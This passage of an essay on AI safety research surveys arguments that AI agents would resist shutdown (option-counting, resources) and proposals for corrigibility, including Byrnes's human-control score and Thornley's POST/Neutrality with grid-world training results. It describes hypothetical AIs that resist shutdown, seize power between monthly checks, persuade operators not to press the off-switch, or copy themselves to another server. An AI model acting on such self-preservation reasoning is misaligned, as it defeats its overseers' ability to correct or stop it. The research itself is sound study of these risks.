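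One could also weight the states instead of counting them equally. One reader asked Turner whether the results would survive if simpler utility functions were more probable. Shah first answered that the results would probably look similar, then withdrew his argument, though he still expected a weaker version of the effect. In the robot's case, the nine finer states could share the one-in-four probability that shutdown had as a whole, which would restore the original figure. But someone would have to justify the weights, and simplicity depends on the language used to measure it.

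Sometimes the environment determines which outcomes count as different. A commenter on Turner's essay described an experiment with chess programs, which normally look some number of moves ahead and evaluate the positions they find. When the experimenters replaced these evaluations with random numbers, versions that looked further ahead consistently beat versions that didn't. The highest random number was more likely to be in a branch with many positions, so the programs made moves that kept their pieces mobile, and mobility is useful in real chess. The rules of chess determined which positions counted as different, and nobody wrote those rules to support a claim about power.

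Wentworth has a similar argument that doesn't require counting. In a strategy game, players can build, destroy and move units, but over long periods mostly their stocks of resources matter. More generally, Wentworth argues, only a few of the things an agent can affect nearby influence what happens far away, so agents with different distant goals compete for the same few things. Money and electricity are plausible examples. Whether something has widespread effects depends on the dynamics, and something that does have them would help with most macroscopic goals under many different groupings. It wouldn't help an AI that only wants to answer its next question truthfully.

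The most robust argument for avoiding shutdown depends on what an agent can still do later. A robot that stays on in 2030 can usually shut itself down in 2049. If it cares only about 2050, staying on keeps four options available (the library, the farm, the mine and shutdown), while shutting down now leaves only shutdown. If shutdown is split into nine states that the robot can choose among, staying on leaves 12 options and shutting down leaves 9. If the library, farm and mine are instead merged into one state, the counts are 2 and 1. Staying on lets the robot reach whichever state it ranks first. Regrouping the states can't reverse this, because every option left after shutting down is also available to a robot that stays on.

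The argument that a robot with preferences about the world in 2050 would resist shutdown fails if the description of 2050 includes the date of the shutdown, because "off since 2030" is then a separate state that the robot can't reach by waiting. Exact microstates always include that date. Defenders of the argument can therefore disagree about which coarse-graining to use, but they must exclude descriptions that contain too much history. Even then, the argument shows only that waiting is never worse for the robot if it takes no effort or resources. How hard the robot would resist depends on how much better it expects the other final states to be.

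This may explain part of a conclusion in the philosopher Christian Tarsney's defence of instrumental convergence. Tarsney thinks power is useful for many goals, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much power could bring about nearly every outcome available from any other position, so we can tell that it has more power without counting states.

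### An AI that cares whether humans remain in control

Byrnes's proposal for corrigibility relies on distinguishing future states from everything else. His planner, which scores plans for both paperclips and human control, gave 0.75 to running a factory under human orders and about 0.53 to seizing the world's steel and handing power back in 2049. Suppose its concept of human control were instead "humans are in control in 2050", and both plans scored 0.9 on it. The factory plan would still score 0.75 overall, but the seizure would now score about 0.93, so the planner would choose it.

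The concept also has to track time finely enough. An AI that checked once a month whether humans were in control might find nothing wrong with taking over for two weeks between checks. A concept that covered every hour would probably be as safe as one that covered every second, so nobody needs to find the one correct time scale. But an AI that could do serious damage within an hour would need a concept that tracked time more finely.

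One commenter thought Byrnes had chosen the wrong kind of preference. Whether people can turn off an AI depends on what *would* happen if they tried, and a ranking of actual histories doesn't include that. Suppose an AI dislikes any history in which someone presses the switch and the AI keeps running. It could avoid such histories by repairing the switch, but also by persuading people never to press it. Byrnes answered that the ranking could also penalize histories in which the AI manipulates people, and could even depend on what the AI's algorithm is trying to do. The commenter replied that if physics is reversible, someone could express the same ranking in terms of states, and that the AI would then be acting like a different kind of agent.

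A simpler version of the idea from the same community gives a history a utility of 0 if the AI ever disables its off-switch, and otherwise a positive number that depends only on the final state. If disabling the switch would lead to a million paperclips and leaving it alone would lead to three hundred, the AI leaves it alone. This utility function combines a preference about the future with a rule about conduct, so it doesn't matter which of the two we call it. The AI's behavior depends heavily on what counts as disabling the switch. If persuading the operator to go home doesn't count, the AI may do that instead.

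Byrnes offered his proposal to rebut an argument that this line of research could never succeed, and he doesn't present it as a plan that will work.

Training for good conduct can also produce preferences about future states. A comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern) argues that training a language model to be helpful, harmless and honest also gives it a preference to remain so. The model would then have some reason to resist changes to its values, unless another preference overrode that reason. Byrnes's second score is meant to be this overriding preference.

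His proposal requires an AI whose concept of human control covers what happens during a plan and excludes manipulation. The AI must also value human control enough for it to outweigh its preference for paperclips. Neither requirement depends on an objective line between states and trajectories.

### Agents that are neutral about when they shut down

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes training AI agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), rather than trying to teach them what human control is. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent can prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step one, however good or bad they are.

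Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, an agent might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single utility function fits these choices, because they violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumption of completeness.

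Real choices rarely settle the date of shutdown with certainty, so Thornley extends the idea to lotteries. With three further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, POST implies that an agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same lengths. He adds that a competent agent won't give up anything to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, if an ice-cream seller spins a wheel to choose your flavour and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

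Together, these conditions imply what he calls Neutrality. Suppose lotteries X and Y give nonzero probability to the same lengths. If X is at least as good as Y for every length, and better for at least one, the agent always chooses X. The agent therefore never gives anything up just to change how long it is likely to run.

Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown:

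| Choice | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90 percent chance) | 3 paperclips (10 percent chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10 percent chance) | 2 paperclips (90 percent chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. The neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length. It allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip in both columns. Thornley argues that almost every real case is similar, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals.

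#### What counts as the same length

POST doesn't depend on the distinction between states and trajectories. Preferences among same-length trajectories can be about paperclips in the final state, honesty along the way, or anything else that doesn't make the agent value resisting shutdown for its own sake. Rewriting them as preferences about final microstates wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, because the exact final state records when the shutdown happened.

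The predicted danger depends on how finely designers measure time. If a coarser clock counted one step and two steps as the same length, the agent could have preferences between all the trajectories in the example. It could then choose based on the averages and resist shutdown. Designers therefore need a clock fine enough that an agent couldn't gain much by delaying shutdown within a single tick.

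A finer clock can affect how useful the agent is. To let agents make investments, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which an agent adds up the expected utility for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose the agent can earn a user $1 now, or $3 at the second step if it is still running. Taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. If the clock instead distinguishes three moments during the first step when a shutdown could happen, taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and investing still scores 3, so the agent no longer invests.

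Designers could correct this, because Thornley's method lets them train an agent to give different lengths different weights. In the paperclip example, the decision to allow shutdown is the same for any positive weights, because it gives the better result for every length.

Thornley discusses two exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button just because that was the most convenient site, which is a reason to have several buttons. An agent might also take successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips. If resisting gave it 10 paperclips instead of 2 after two steps, Neutrality would no longer settle the choice, and Neutrality+ would favour resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley expects such an agent to resist with as little effort as possible, since succeeding that way would be even better evidence of power. In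 his example, the low-effort attempt raises its chance of reaching the second step only from 10 percent to 10.01 percent.

#### The training experiments

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to train this neutrality in small grid worlds. In the paper's main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The grid contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent can reach the most valuable coin only on a longer run.

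The researchers grouped runs into sets of 64 and reduced the reward for lengths the agent had already chosen often in the same set. With their settings, an agent that had just made three long runs would get about 0.85 times the usual reward for a fourth, and about 1.17 times for a short one. The agent couldn't see or remember its earlier runs, so it couldn't deliberately alternate between lengths. Its best policy was to choose the length at random and then collect the most valuable coins it could in that time.

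After about 131,000 runs, ten agents trained this way had an average neutrality of 0.99. Neutrality is the entropy of an agent's choice of length, and 1 is an even split. Ten agents with an ordinary reward function scored 0.20, which corresponds to choosing one of the lengths about 97 percent of the time. The neutral agents collected 90 percent of the coin value available for the lengths they chose, and the ordinary agents collected 94 percent. Both kinds learned to collect coins about equally fast.

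In another test, the researchers gave the coins for the two lengths different values. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other, so the agents still chose the less rewarding length at least 11 percent of the time. Thornley and colleagues take this as a sign that designers need to make the rewards for different lengths only roughly equal.

These agents chose at random between runs of fixed lengths, as POST requires. The experiments didn't test whether they would refuse to give something up for a better chance of a longer run. The link between the two behaviours depends on Thornley's theoretical conditions, and the researchers planned to test whether agents based on language models meet them. The agents also used simple tables of probabilities instead of neural networks.

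The grid worlds avoid one more difficulty because each run has a clear end. Suppose an AI copies itself to a second server and its operators switch off the first. Whether its trajectory has ended depends on whether we count the copy as part of the agent, which is a choice of frame. Thornley replies that exact copies would also be neutral about shutdown, and that an AI would find it hard to build successors that weren't. That neutrality would help the operators switch off the copy too. But an AI that treated the copy as part of itself might see losing the first server as an ordinary setback rather than a shutdown, and its neutrality about shutdown wouldn't stop it from trying to prevent that.
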